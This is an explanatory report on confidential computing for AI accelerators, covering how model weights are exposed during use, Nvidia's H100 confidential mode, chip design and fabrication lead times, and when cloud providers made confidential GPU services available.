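# Hardware lead times for confidential computing and tamper-resistant AI accelerators

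## Why weights are exposed during use and why chip protection takes years

Confidential computing protects data while a processor works on it. The work runs inside a region of the chip that the machine's operator cannot read or change, and the chip produces signed evidence of what it is running. Makers of server processors (CPUs) brought the technique to market first. AI accelerators are the chips that train and run AI models, including data-center graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPU. Nvidia extended confidential computing to accelerators in 2023. Tamper resistance, by contrast, is a chip's ability to withstand a person who physically opens, probes or manipulates it.

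AI developers want confidential computing and tamper-resistant accelerators to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Both require circuits and packaging that engineers must build into the hardware, so their availability depends on chip production schedules. The lead time, from deciding that a protection is needed to using it at the required scale, can be several years.

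### Where the weights lie open

Developers spend heavily to train a model's weights on an enormous body of data, and anyone who copies the weights avoids almost all of that expense. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a finished model. A thief also needs the model's architecture, which defines how the weights fit together, but might infer it from the weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked.

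Suppose a developer rents GPUs from a cloud company it does not fully trust, perhaps because the data center is in a country whose authorities can compel the local staff. The developer encrypts the weight file before uploading it and encrypts the network connection, which protects the weights from disk theft and wiretaps but not while the model is running. The GPU answers a user by multiplying the user's input by the weights, and its arithmetic circuits need the unencrypted numbers. The server therefore decrypts the file and loads the weights into memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs.

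Plenty of software on that server can access the memory. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by the Substack author elsiejang1, lists the operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical server among several customers' virtual machines) and the cloud company's administrative tools. An employee with the right privileges, or an intruder who has taken over any of those layers, can copy the weights without breaking any encryption. The developer can't keep the server offline, because customers expect to reach the model over the internet at any hour.

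### What a trusted execution environment provides

The hardware solution is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a processor that should keep outsiders, including the machine's operator and operating system, from reading or changing the data inside or modifying the code that runs there. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX let a CPU protect an entire virtual machine this way, making it a confidential virtual machine. The hypervisor still starts and stops the virtual machine and allots it processor time, but cannot read its contents.

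Without attestation, the developer has only the cloud company's word that any of this is switched on. Attestation gives the developer a signed report from the chip, identifying the chip, its firmware (the low-level code that operates it) and its settings. In outline, the developer first sends its weights in encrypted form and keeps the key. The confidential virtual machine then starts, and the processor signs a report with a secret key that the manufacturer fixed in the chip. The developer checks the signature and compares the reported firmware and settings with the values it expects. Only if both checks pass does it release the decryption key, over a channel that ends inside the TEE. If the cloud company had loaded altered firmware, the report would differ and the developer would withhold the key.

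All of this depends on the root of trust, the part of the chip that holds its identity key and checks the first code the chip runs. An attacker who controls that first code can make every later check pass.

CPUs have long offered protected environments, and elsiejang1 dates ARM's TrustZone to 2004, Intel's SGX to 2015 and AMD's SEV to 2017. These do little for AI weights by themselves. The CPU coordinates a language model's work, but the GPU does most of the computing, so an attacker who can read GPU memory can take the weights even if CPU memory is protected. The protected area therefore has to include the accelerator. Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to make that possible, and it protects its memory by blocking access, without encrypting the contents.

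Every such product comes with a threat model, a statement of which attackers and attacks the product is meant to resist and which it is not. Even if the product works perfectly, customers can't rely on it to stop attacks it isn't meant to resist.

### Hostile software, an opened server, an opened chip

Buyers cannot tell from the word "confidential" which attackers a product stops. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI models against the most capable states, calls for accelerators to keep protecting a model even when the host computer is compromised, someone intercepts the connections between components, or someone physically attacks the hardware. Each of these threats requires its own engineering.

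In a rented data center, a hostile administrator might alter the hypervisor and try to read GPU memory. One person could attack thousands of machines this way without physical access to any of them. Isolation circuits that block the host's requests stop this attack, even if the weights are unencrypted in memory.

An attacker with physical access to the hardware can install an interposer, a device that sits between two components, such as a CPU and its memory modules, and reads or alters the signals passing between them. Blocking the host's requests does not stop this, because the interposer records the signals themselves. The defense is to encrypt everything that leaves the chip package, which requires encryption circuits fast enough to keep up with each link. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes another physical attack, in which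 the attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's supply voltage at the instant the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without countermeasures, the check can wrongly pass.

The third attacker opens the chip package, which contains the compute cores and, beside them, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that hold the weights in use. Thiergart and colleagues point out that data inside the package is unencrypted during computation, so encrypting links outside the package does not help. The remaining defense is physical protection. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone broke in, which may deter an operator who expects inspections. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion and erases keys or disables the chip before the attacker gets further.

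Makers of small security modules have built tamper-resistant enclosures for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the US government's FIPS 140 standard. Protecting AI accelerators this way means enclosing larger hardware that gives off a lot of heat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists robust anti-tamper techniques against well-resourced attackers as an open problem.

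When Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026, the available commercial products excluded physical attacks from their threat models. The products could therefore help protect the developer against the administrator, but they came with no promise of protection against the technician.

### How an accelerator is made, and how long each stage takes

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides chipmaking into thirteen steps, many of them overlapping. Planners first set targets for performance, power and cost. Architects then decide the chip's main blocks, the area each may occupy and the connections between them. In detailed design, engineers write the RTL (register-transfer level), a precise description of the circuit's behavior in a specialized programming language, and test it against enormous numbers of simulated cases. This testing, called verification, can take up to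 70% of a project's effort. When it reaches its targets, managers declare an RTL freeze, after which only bug fixes may enter the design. Software then turns the RTL into a physical layout of transistors and wires, and at tapeout the company sends the finished layout to the factory.

A high-performance chip on a leading manufacturing process usually takes two to three years from concept to tapeout, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip*. Tom's Hardware estimates that designing a custom chip from scratch takes one and a half to two years.

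Fabrication then adds two to five months, depending on the estimate. Wong and colleagues report 8 to 12 weeks from tapeout to first silicon, the first working samples, but 3 to 4 months for fabrication as a step in the full production sequence. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang 2026) cites a 2021 industry figure of about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. A customer can save several weeks by paying for priority.

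The first chips made from a new design, known as first silicon, are seldom sold. Engineers package them, test them and look for faults, and most teams plan for at least one revised version, called a stepping. A small revision changes some of the wiring layers. A large one repeats much of the verification and usually needs a complete new set of masks, the templates used to print the circuit, which adds months and tens of millions of dollars. In a 2024 survey that Wang cites, only 14% of custom-chip projects had working first silicon and 75% had fallen behind schedule. A vendor sponsored the survey and respondents reported their own results, so it is better evidence that delays are normal than of how long they last.

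Teams write firmware and drivers during the design phase on emulators, large arrays of programmable chips that imitate the new one at about 50 MHz. This is slower than real silicon but roughly a thousand times faster than simulating the circuit in software, and fast enough to start an operating system months before the samples arrive. The finished chip then goes onto boards and into servers, which have their own validation rounds. Meta's engineers describe separate engineering, design and production tests before a server enters mass production (@Scale, 2025). A cloud company must then integrate the server into its own systems before renting it out.

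Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip for running models, is a recent example of these lead times. OpenAI designed it with the chipmaker Broadcom. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the design went from start to tapeout in nine months, which OpenAI had earlier said it believed to be the fastest cycle ever for an advanced high-performance chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months, from the first hiring for the team in mid-2024 to tapeout in November 2025. In August 2026 they reported three months of testing on real silicon, which implies that samples arrived around May, half a year after tapeout. A second stepping was already in the factory. OpenAI planned to start using the chip by the end of 2026, about thirteen months after tapeout, and Shan and colleagues expected most of the output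 in late 2027, about two years after tapeout. Nvidia was somewhat quicker with its Rubin generation, which taped out in October 2025 and had its first customer systems the following August.

AI is shortening the design phase and may soon shorten it much more. OpenAI partly credits its own models for how quickly Jalapeño was designed, though Tom's Hardware adds that Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes an AI agent that designed an inference accelerator in roughly 80 hours. Tom's Hardware reports that a task at Nvidia that used to take eight engineers ten months now takes one GPU a night, although the company still sees chip design without human input as a long way off.

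None of this speeds up wafer fabrication, and Wang objects that even in the design phase, a quickly generated circuit still has to pass verification. Negele studied the later stages, from tapeout to mass production, in *Acceleration potential in the GPU design-to-manufacturing pipeline* and concluded that design firms could probably speed them up by spending more than is now economically viable.

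### The last moment to add a security feature

How late a protection can enter depends on whether it needs new circuits.

| Stage the chip has reached | Security changes still possible | Consequence for the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Any, including a new root of trust or encryption on every link | Part of the normal plan |
| Detailed design, before RTL freeze | Additional blocks, if the chip has room for them | More verification |
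| After RTL freeze | Fixes to existing features, under formal change control | Repeated checks, possibly a later tapeout |
| After tapeout | Small repairs in the wiring, or new circuits in a major stepping | Months, and new masks |
| In customers' hands | Firmware and driver updates that use circuits already present; add-on devices and enclosures | No new chip needed |

A design team can buy some of what it needs before the design is frozen. Wong and colleagues estimate that companies write only 20 to 30% of a modern chip's RTL themselves and license or reuse the rest, and encryption blocks are among the parts they can buy. A purchased block still takes up chip area and uses power, and engineers must still verify how it works with the rest of the chip.

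The last row of the table is the exception to long hardware lead times. O'Gara and colleagues note that a firmware or driver update can add new protections if the chip already has a TEE or secure boot, which allows only firmware with a valid signature to run. An update cannot add an encryption engine to a chip that lacks one. The manufacturer holds the signing keys, so an update normally needs its cooperation.

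A requirement that reaches the chipmaker after the architecture is settled will therefore usually have to wait for the next generation. Thiergart and colleagues advise AI developers to approach vendors during the architecture phase because they cannot influence the roadmap afterwards. Even then, the vendor has reasons to resist. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that when security circuits share a chip with the computing circuits, better security can mean delaying or changing the entire product. Wong and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs billions of dollars.

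Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major architectural change takes about three years from design to rollout, though they caution that Nvidia does not publish its schedules. They guess that such a change would take one to four years to reach all the leading accelerator designs. Older chips would stay useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on estimates from the research group Epoch AI. In total, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts work for protected chips to displace unprotected ones. A developer that can keep its most valuable model on new machines does not need to wait for the older chips to be displaced.

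### Dates that mark a feature's progress

The nine and sixteen months for Jalapeño describe the same chip with two different starting points. Comparing lead times across products requires fixed milestones, and six of them cover the life of a security feature:

- The first prototype or stated requirement is the earliest public evidence that someone built the protection or asked for it.
- The announcement is the day the chipmaker commits itself in public to offering the feature.
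- Shipment is the day customers start to receive chips that contain the necessary circuits, whether or not the firmware can use them yet.
- The vendor release is the day the chipmaker declares the feature ready for production use.
- The cloud release is the day a customer can rent the feature as a generally available service.
- Release at the scale of a frontier model comes when the protection works across all the accelerators that a leading model occupies together.

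The last date matters because a frontier model's weights run to terabytes and must be spread over many accelerators. Protection that works on only one GPU leaves the weights exposed wherever the accelerators exchange data.

### RAND's five security levels

Developers and governments often state how much protection a model needs using the five security levels (SL1 to SL5) that RAND defined in 2024. Each level is defined by the attackers it can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs and experienced hackers who attack at random. SL2 covers professionals making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort. SL3 covers criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled insiders. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The most capable nations can carry out more than a hundred of these operations a year. SL5 covers the few operations that the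 world's most capable states give top priority.

This scheme introduces encryption of stored weights at SL1, encryption in transit at SL2, and confidential computing at SL4. According to elsiejang1's summary, RAND requires the TEE to resist physical attack, to generate the key to the weights and never release it, and to run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's answers. RAND judged in mid-2024 that confidential computing on GPUs was not yet ready for production and that no organization could then reach SL5. The experts it interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the strategic next step for protecting weights. They disagreed much more about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

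## Nvidia's H100, the first confidential GPU

RAND reached that judgment within weeks of Nvidia's April 2024 announcement that confidential computing was generally available on the H100. By then, researchers had been publishing designs for confidential GPUs for more than five years. Only a GPU maker can change a GPU's hardware, so the researchers tested their designs by emulating the changes.

### Designs tested by emulation

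Software on the host computer, called the driver, controls each GPU and decides which parts of its memory belong to which program. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) identified this as a large opening for attackers. Someone who takes over the host can make the driver map a victim's GPU memory into the attacker's program and read it, even if the victim's CPU code runs inside a TEE.

A design from Microsoft Research and the University of Lisbon moves final control over GPU memory from the driver to the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives the driver's instructions. It divides the memory into three regions. The host can read and write the unprotected region. In the protected region, the driver can decide where data goes but cannot read it. Only the command processor can access the hidden region, where it stores encryption keys and a record of who owns each page of memory.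 If the driver tries to assign a page that already belongs to another user, the command processor rejects the request. It frees a page only on a request authenticated with the owner's key, and the page is wiped before anyone else can use it. A secret that the manufacturer burns into the chip lets the GPU sign attestation reports.

Volos and colleagues could leave the compute cores, the memory management unit and the memory controller unchanged because they trusted the memory inside the GPU package, reasoning that opening a package and tapping its connections is extremely hard. Encrypting that memory would have reduced its capacity and bandwidth. The ownership record would take up only 12 MB on a GPU with 6 GB of memory.

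Commercial command processors are not programmable, so the team emulated the new commands in software. Each command triggered an interrupt, and a program on the host then did what the modified chip would have done. On an Nvidia GTX Titan Black card, the protection slowed an option-pricing program by 26% and the training of a small neural network on handwritten digits by 33%. It slowed an image classifier by 17%, assuming a hypothetical hardware engine for decrypting commands. Without the engine, the emulated slowdown during training was 53%. A protected transfer of 64 MB took 177 milliseconds, compared with 11 for an ordinary one, which the researchers attributed to missing encryption and hashing instructions in the GPU and CPU.

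Jang, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs*, instead left the GPU unmodified. Their system, HIX, moves the driver into an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area for a single process, and changes the CPU side so that only this enclave can reach the GPU's controls. The hardware that routes traffic over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-in devices, blocks any change of route once the enclave has started. The team emulated these changes in a virtual machine connected to a real Nvidia GTX 580. Across nine benchmark programs, the average slowdown was about 27%. One compute-heavy program lost almost no speed, while a program that moved a lot of data took two and a half times as long. Leaving the GPU unmodified made security weaker, since an attacker with physical access could still inject traffic on the PCIe bus or read the GPU's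 memory.

Neither design protected against side channels, which are clues such as timing that leak information without direct access to the data. In *Telekine* (2020), Hunt, Jia and colleagues demonstrated a new attack to show that this omission left a real danger. Chipmakers could experiment more freely with hardware. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) presented experimental hardware extensions for the British company Graphcore's AI accelerator, with software that removes the need to trust the host's CPU.

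Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave up on new hardware because, they wrote, many of the proposals required changes with "a long lead time to deploy in production environments". Their alternative, Honeycomb, analyzes GPU programs in software before they run. By the time they published it, Nvidia was already selling a GPU with the necessary circuits.

### Ampere: a partial mode borrowed from video protection

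Nvidia started from the copy protection its GPUs use for Hollywood films. To stop users from copying decoded video frames, the GPU keeps them in a protected region of memory. If an engine (one of the GPU's specialized units) reads from that region and then tries to write outside it, the hardware raises a fault. The exception is a secured display engine, which can send the frames to a screen. Dhanuskodi, Guha and colleagues (2024) recall in *Creating the First Confidential GPUs* that a few Nvidia engineers wondered whether the same mechanism could protect computation.

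They found that the Ampere generation of GPUs, which includes the A100, already had most of what a partial version needed. New firmware could set aside a protected region in which programs compute normally. Only SEC2, a small security controller on the GPU, could copy data out of the region, and it encrypted the data first. Nvidia called the feature Ampere Protected Memory, partly to avoid confusion with full confidential computing. It kept data confidential, but an attacker could still read the code, and could alter code or data, for example to make the GPU return wrong answers.

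Microsoft offered the feature to selected Azure customers in spring 2022, on virtual machines with up to four A100s. Microsoft's *Azure Confidential Computing with NVIDIA GPUs for Trustworthy AI* describes a year of close work with Nvidia to reach this preview, even though the chips needed no change. According to *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by an Nvidia and a Microsoft engineer, the preview used virtual machines that verify what they boot but are not confidential virtual machines. The GPU's attestation was also only partial. The limited preview was still running a year after launch.

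In a 2022 article on the A100 feature, Microsoft's researchers listed the requirements for a complete design. The GPU would need a mode that isolates all its sensitive state from the host, and an on-chip root of trust that can attest to all its firmware. The driver would have to check the attestation and encrypt traffic to the GPU. Links between GPUs would need hardware encryption, and the operating system and hypervisor would need a safe way to attach a GPU to a confidential virtual machine. Most of this list became, in effect, the specification for Nvidia's next generation, though the H100 protected links between GPUs only indirectly.

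### How the H100 protects a running model

The H100 was the first chip of Nvidia's Hopper generation. Its confidential mode extends a confidential virtual machine on the CPU to include the GPU. Nvidia's driver runs inside that virtual machine, and the design treats everything between the driver and the GPU as untrusted, including the hypervisor and the PCIe bus.

The host chooses whether the H100 runs in confidential mode by writing a setting to a small memory chip attached to the GPU and then resetting the GPU. On restart, the GPU's firmware wipes the memory and registers, sets up a firewall, and only then opens the PCIe connection. A dishonest host could choose the wrong setting, such as a developer mode that uses the same software paths with the protections off. The user can detect this because the attestation report records the mode.

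During the restart, the root of trust on the chip starts a sequence in which each stage checks Nvidia's signature on the next one before running it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the sequence from driver code, patents and a post by an Nvidia engineer. It starts with a separate security microcontroller, on boards that have one, followed by a processor that handles early security, the processor that manages the GPU, and finally SEC2. During the sequence, the chip records hashes (digital fingerprints) of its firmware and settings in storage that later software cannot overwrite. This process, called measured boot, provides the evidence for attestation.

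In confidential mode, most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region. A PCIe firewall prevents the CPU from reading or writing this region, and another firewall blocks access from other GPUs connected over NVLink, Nvidia's direct link between GPUs. A new filter hides most of the GPU's control registers, the settings through which a host normally manages the device. Gu and colleagues tested the filter by reading all 16 MB of the register space, four bytes at a time. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned nonzero values. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did, or 1,042 fields, and Nvidia has not documented the purpose of every one.

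The hardware also stops data from leaking out of the protected region. The compute engines, which do the model's arithmetic, cannot write outside it. Copy engines can, but the hardware encrypts whatever they send out. The engines work on unencrypted data at full speed inside the region because Nvidia, like Volos and colleagues, treats the high-bandwidth memory in the package as safe from common physical attack tools.

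When the driver loads, it and the GPU perform a key exchange that gives them a shared secret without sending it over the bus. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys derived from this secret. Thirty-two belong to the copy engines, which use a different key for each direction of transfer and different keys for user programs than for the operating system.

The CPU's protections prevent the GPU from reading the confidential virtual machine's memory directly, so the driver encrypts the model's weights and places them in a bounce buffer, a staging area in ordinary memory that both sides can reach. A copy engine fetches the encrypted weights, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into the protected region. The model's outputs travel back the same way. Commands and GPU programs also cross the bus encrypted and signed. Each message uses the next value of a counter that both ends keep,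 so the receiver rejects an old message that an attacker records and resends.

Transfers between two H100s need similar staging. A copy engine in the sending GPU encrypts the data, which crosses NVLink into the receiving GPU's unprotected memory. A copy engine there decrypts it into the protected region. The GPUs cannot read each other's memory directly, as they would in normal operation.

**Checking before releasing the key.** Nvidia burns a unique private identity key into the fuses of every H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacture. After each full reset the GPU produces a fresh attestation key, which the identity key certifies. Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, Nvidia's white paper, and Gu and colleagues describe how a user relies on these keys. A program called a verifier sends the GPU a random number, which the GPU must include in its signed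 report. It then checks:

- that the certificates lead back to Nvidia's root certificate, so that the GPU is genuine
- that Nvidia has not revoked any of the certificates
- that the signature is valid and the random number is the one just sent, which rules out an old report
- that up to 64 measurements match the reference values Nvidia publishes for that driver and firmware version.

If any check fails, the GPU should not run the user's programs. If all pass, software in the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready. A developer protecting weights must also check the CPU. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that on Azure, software in the virtual machine can add the GPU's measurements to the machine's record, which AMD's processor attests to. A remote key server can then check the CPU and GPU together before it sends the key to the weights. Once the job ends, a reset wipes the memory and the session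 keys before the GPU can serve another customer.

### What the user still has to trust

The scheme replaces trust in the cloud company with trust in Nvidia, AMD or Intel. Nvidia signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the service that reports revoked certificates. Users can run the verifier themselves or use Nvidia's remote service, but a fully offline verifier may work with stale revocation data. Dhanuskodi and colleagues say measuring every register and all of the memory would be impractical, so the measurements cover only the registers that matter most for security and checks that the confidential mode is properly configured.

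Much of the implementation is closed, so outsiders cannot easily confirm that it works as described. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, intercepted traffic between the driver and the GPU on a server with H100s and examined six paths that data can take. On the path for management commands, the GPU and driver encrypted the contents but left most of the metadata readable. A hostile host could see which calls were in progress and might reorder, repeat or drop some. Transfer times could also reveal how much data was moving. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia. They could not reach a conclusion about the path that ordinary GPU programs use for their data, which would also carry model weights, because that software is closed-source.

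Nertney lists software attacks, replayed messages and rollback to old firmware among the threats the H100 is meant to resist. The list also includes "basic physical attacks", such as interposers on the PCIe bus or the CPU's memory. It does not include sophisticated physical attacks or denial of service.

### Reused parts and new silicon

Dhanuskodi and colleagues write that they requested the features "late in the H100 hardware development phase", and that teams across Nvidia worked together to find a way to include them. They do not say how late the request came, but new circuits usually have to enter a design before the RTL freeze, so it probably came before then. Much of the design already existed, which helps explain why Nvidia could still accommodate the request.

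| Part of the protection | Origin |
|---|---|
| Signature checks on GPU firmware | Nvidia's V100, two data-center generations earlier |
| Encrypted firmware, revocation of old versions, defenses against fault injection | The Turing and Ampere generations |
| Memory region that engines cannot copy data out of | Video protection, then Ampere Protected Memory |
| SEC2 controller that decrypts incoming data | Ampere |
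| Confidential virtual machine to hold the driver | AMD's and Intel's CPUs |
| Root of trust on the GPU die, with measured boot | New in Hopper, according to Nvidia |
| Encrypting copy engines as a way out of protected memory | New in Hopper; on Ampere only SEC2 had this role |
| Filter that hides control registers from the host | New in Hopper |
| Secure firmware, driver paths and attestation services | New software |

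Sources differ on what the A100 already had. In its 2022 article, Microsoft also credits the A100 with a hardware root of trust and measured boot, whereas Nertney describes the Ampere version as an external microcontroller that checked the GPU's firmware. At a minimum, Hopper moved the root of trust onto the GPU die.

The new circuits sit at the edges of the chip's compute hardware, where data enters and leaves. Nvidia did not have to redesign the compute cores or encrypt the high-bandwidth memory, either of which would have been far harder to add late. Volos and colleagues had also concluded in 2018 that the changes could be confined to these edges, and Microsoft credits their paper as one of two that defined its vision for confidential GPUs.

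Nvidia also had an easier problem than Graviton did. Intel's SGX, the main model for a TEE when Graviton was designed, protects individual processes, and a protected process cannot call the operating system or its drivers. The GPU therefore had to protect against a driver that might be hostile. AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines can contain the driver. This advance in CPU hardware let Nvidia trust the driver, fence off most of the GPU's memory as a single block, and do without Graviton's page-by-page record of ownership.

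### From announcement to general access

Nvidia announced the H100 in March 2022. Its press release, which TimesTech carried as *NVIDIA Announced Next-Generation Accelerated Computing Platform with NVIDIA Hopper Architecture*, called the chip the world's first accelerator with confidential computing. Nvidia was already working with Microsoft, and a 2023 Microsoft post refers to three years of collaboration, which puts the start around 2020. Chips with the features were on sale less than three years later. The time from the engineers' request to the finished chip is unknown because nobody has published the date of the request.

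The H100's security software arrived after the chip. *Nvidia Hopper H100*, a page by the German confidential computing company Edgeless Systems, dates the chip's market release to late 2022. Early buyers could not use its protective circuits until July 2023, when Nvidia released an update to CUDA, its programming platform. Nertney's white paper, dated 25 July, describes this update as early access. It warns that the software might not yet support every claim in the paper and advises developers to use only representative data and code, so they were not supposed to use it with valuable models.

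The feature also relied on other companies, according to Nvidia's early-access announcement. It required a server CPU that supported confidential virtual machines, and Intel had enabled TDX only for selected customers. AMD's processors were ready, but the host and guest needed particular versions of the Linux kernel, the hypervisor and the server's startup firmware. Microsoft had to change how Linux handles PCIe devices inside a confidential virtual machine before it could attach the GPU.

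Dhanuskodi and colleagues wrote before the final release that it had to wait because Nvidia was still optimizing performance and wanted enough "security soak time", a period of use in which flaws can come to light. Nvidia then announced general access with CUDA 12.4, citing performance improvements and a hardened driver as the main additions.

Sources differ slightly on the dates of the preview and the general release. Nvidia's *Confidential Compute*, a listing of the company's blog posts, dates the general-access announcement to 25 April 2024. McDowell (2024), in *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing*, an analyst's note of 30 April, says the feature became generally available "this week". McDowell also places the preview in August 2023, some weeks after the date on Nvidia's white paper. Nvidia's own dates are the better evidence, because McDowell may have been counting from when the news reached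 customers. By Nvidia's dates, its general release came nine months after early access, about a year and a half after the first chips shipped, 25 months after the H100 was announced, and five and a half years after Graviton.

Azure opened a preview of confidential H100 machines in November 2023, as Microsoft's *Preview* (2023) records, five months before Nvidia declared the feature ready. The general-access release supported only part of what the hardware was designed to do, passing a single GPU through to a confidential virtual machine. Nvidia listed two versions of the H100 that plug into ordinary servers and left out the HGX boards that join eight GPUs for the largest models. When Gu and colleagues examined an eight-GPU H100 server for their 2026 paper, confidential mode on it still worked with only one GPU at a time.

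## From H100 silicon to a service that customers could rent

Nvidia's April 2024 release let anyone who owned suitable servers use the H100's confidential mode in production. Developers who rent GPUs had to wait for a cloud company to build a service around it. Microsoft opened the first one in September 2024, nearly two years after H100s began to ship, and Google followed in July 2025.

| Date | Step | Time since H100s began to ship (approximate) |
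|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Nvidia's early-access software | 9 months |
| November 2023 | Microsoft announces a preview on Azure | 1 year |
| April 2024 | Nvidia's vendor release, for one GPU | 1½ years |
| September 2024 | Azure's cloud release | just under 2 years |
| April 2025 | Google's public preview | 2½ years |
| July 2025 | Google's cloud release | 2¾ years |
| During 2025 | Nvidia's vendor release of a mode for eight GPUs | over 2 years |

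### Two services, ten months apart

Customers had to sign up for Microsoft's November 2023 preview on Azure, and some probably had to wait, because Nvidia described the machines at the time as "coming soon to private preview". During the preview, OpenAI tested confidential transcription with Whisper, its speech-recognition model. Other customers analyzed video feeds or pooled transaction records from several subsidiaries of a financial group.

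Microsoft announced its finished service on 24 September 2024, available in two regions, East US2 and West Europe (Hande, 2024, *General Availability*). Each virtual machine had one H100, 40 virtual processor cores from an AMD server chip and 320 GB of ordinary memory. Hande recommended it for small to medium-sized models, such as Whisper, Stable Diffusion and Llama 2. Nvidia's post about the launch, Su's *Now in General Availability*, called Azure the first cloud provider to offer confidential computing on H100s.

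Google had announced a more ambitious plan that April. In *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads*, Lugani and Porter (2024) promised confidential versions of Google's A3 machines with Protected PCIe, Nvidia's name for a mode that covers eight GPUs together. A later note on their post dates the preview to October 2024, but Google Cloud's *release notes* date it to 25 April 2025. The earlier date probably refers to a preview for selected customers. On 31 July 2025, Google made a confidential machine with a single H100 generally available. *From clicks to clusters*, by Young and Lugani, lists it in three zones, two in the United States and one in the Netherlands. Google then offered the same Intel protection without a GPU in 21 zones.

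Any new GPU takes time to reach the cloud, so part of these delays was unrelated to security. Futurum Group's *Google Cloud Set to Launch NVIDIA-Powered A3 GPU Virtual Machines* forecast that ordinary H100 machines would reach Google Cloud in September 2023. On that schedule, Google's customers waited about 22 months longer for a confidential H100 than for an ordinary one.

### What the cloud companies were waiting for

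Nvidia declared its own software ready roughly 18 months into the 23 that preceded Azure's release, so most of Azure's delay was due to Nvidia. Microsoft needed only five more months, partly because it had been running a preview since the previous autumn. Google took another ten months, probably because of the processors in its servers.

Microsoft chose AMD processors, which were ready in 2023. Google's A3 machines use Intel's Sapphire Rapids processors, so Google had to wait for TDX. In April 2024, Nvidia listed only the next Intel generation, Emerald Rapids, as supported. Google previewed TDX on machines without GPUs in March 2024 and released it that September, the same month as Azure's GPU service. It added the H100 in July 2025.

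Operating systems also needed work. At the vendor release, Nvidia supported Ubuntu 22.04 with specially modified kernels, and it expected the standard Linux kernel to work from version 6.9. *Ubuntu Confidential VMs Now Available on Google Cloud A3* (Huang, 2025) reported that Ubuntu was still the only operating system that supported Google's confidential GPUs. In June 2025, remote attestation stopped working on Google's confidential machines for customers who used the latest Ubuntu or SUSE release, and Google advised them to go back to an older one.

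Attestation requires services that stay online and up to date, because the reports from the CPU and the GPU have to be checked against expected values that change with new firmware and drivers. Google connected its machines to its own attestation service and to one run by Intel. With Intel's service, the developer does not have to rely on the cloud company to vouch for itself. In October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of AMD's reports on Google Cloud, and Google warned that customers' checking software might fail. The security blog Unmitigated Risk cites a survey in which 84% of IT leaders called validating attestation their top challenge in adopting confidential computing. The survey covered confidential computing generally, and it is better evidence of why customers were slow to adopt such services than of why cloud companies were slow to launch them.

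Firmware came from several companies. For early access, Nvidia listed the startup firmware needed on servers from two manufacturers and told owners of other servers to ask their manufacturer. One firmware version for eight-H100 boards made a GPU or switch more likely to disappear from the PCIe bus when the server was power-cycled. Nvidia fixed this in the next version, which it made the minimum for its eight-GPU mode.

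Nvidia spent the nine months between early access and the vendor release on the "security soak" and the performance work it wanted to finish. During that time, developers could not trust the system with valuable weights.

The production version still lacked key rotation. A long-running service needs to change its encryption keys because encryption becomes weaker when too much data passes under one key. Nertney had written in 2023 that Nvidia's software did this automatically, but in the release notes Nvidia (2024) listed it as missing and told users to shut down and restart the virtual machine to get new keys. By August 2025 the company had removed this limitation for single H100s.

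### Why one GPU was too few

The limit of one GPU per virtual machine made the first services nearly useless for frontier models, however well the protection worked.

Azure used the H100 NVL, which has 94 GB of memory. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a model with 47 billion parameters would fill that memory, leaving no room for the data the model generates while it runs. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, estimated that one GPU could hold about 30 billion parameters. Storing a terabyte of weights alone would take at least 11 of these GPUs.

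A developer could keep part of the model in the server's ordinary memory and move it to the GPU in pieces as needed, but every transfer has to be encrypted. *PipeLLM* (2024) reports that confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 88.2% in a test of this method with OPT-66B, which needs 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB.

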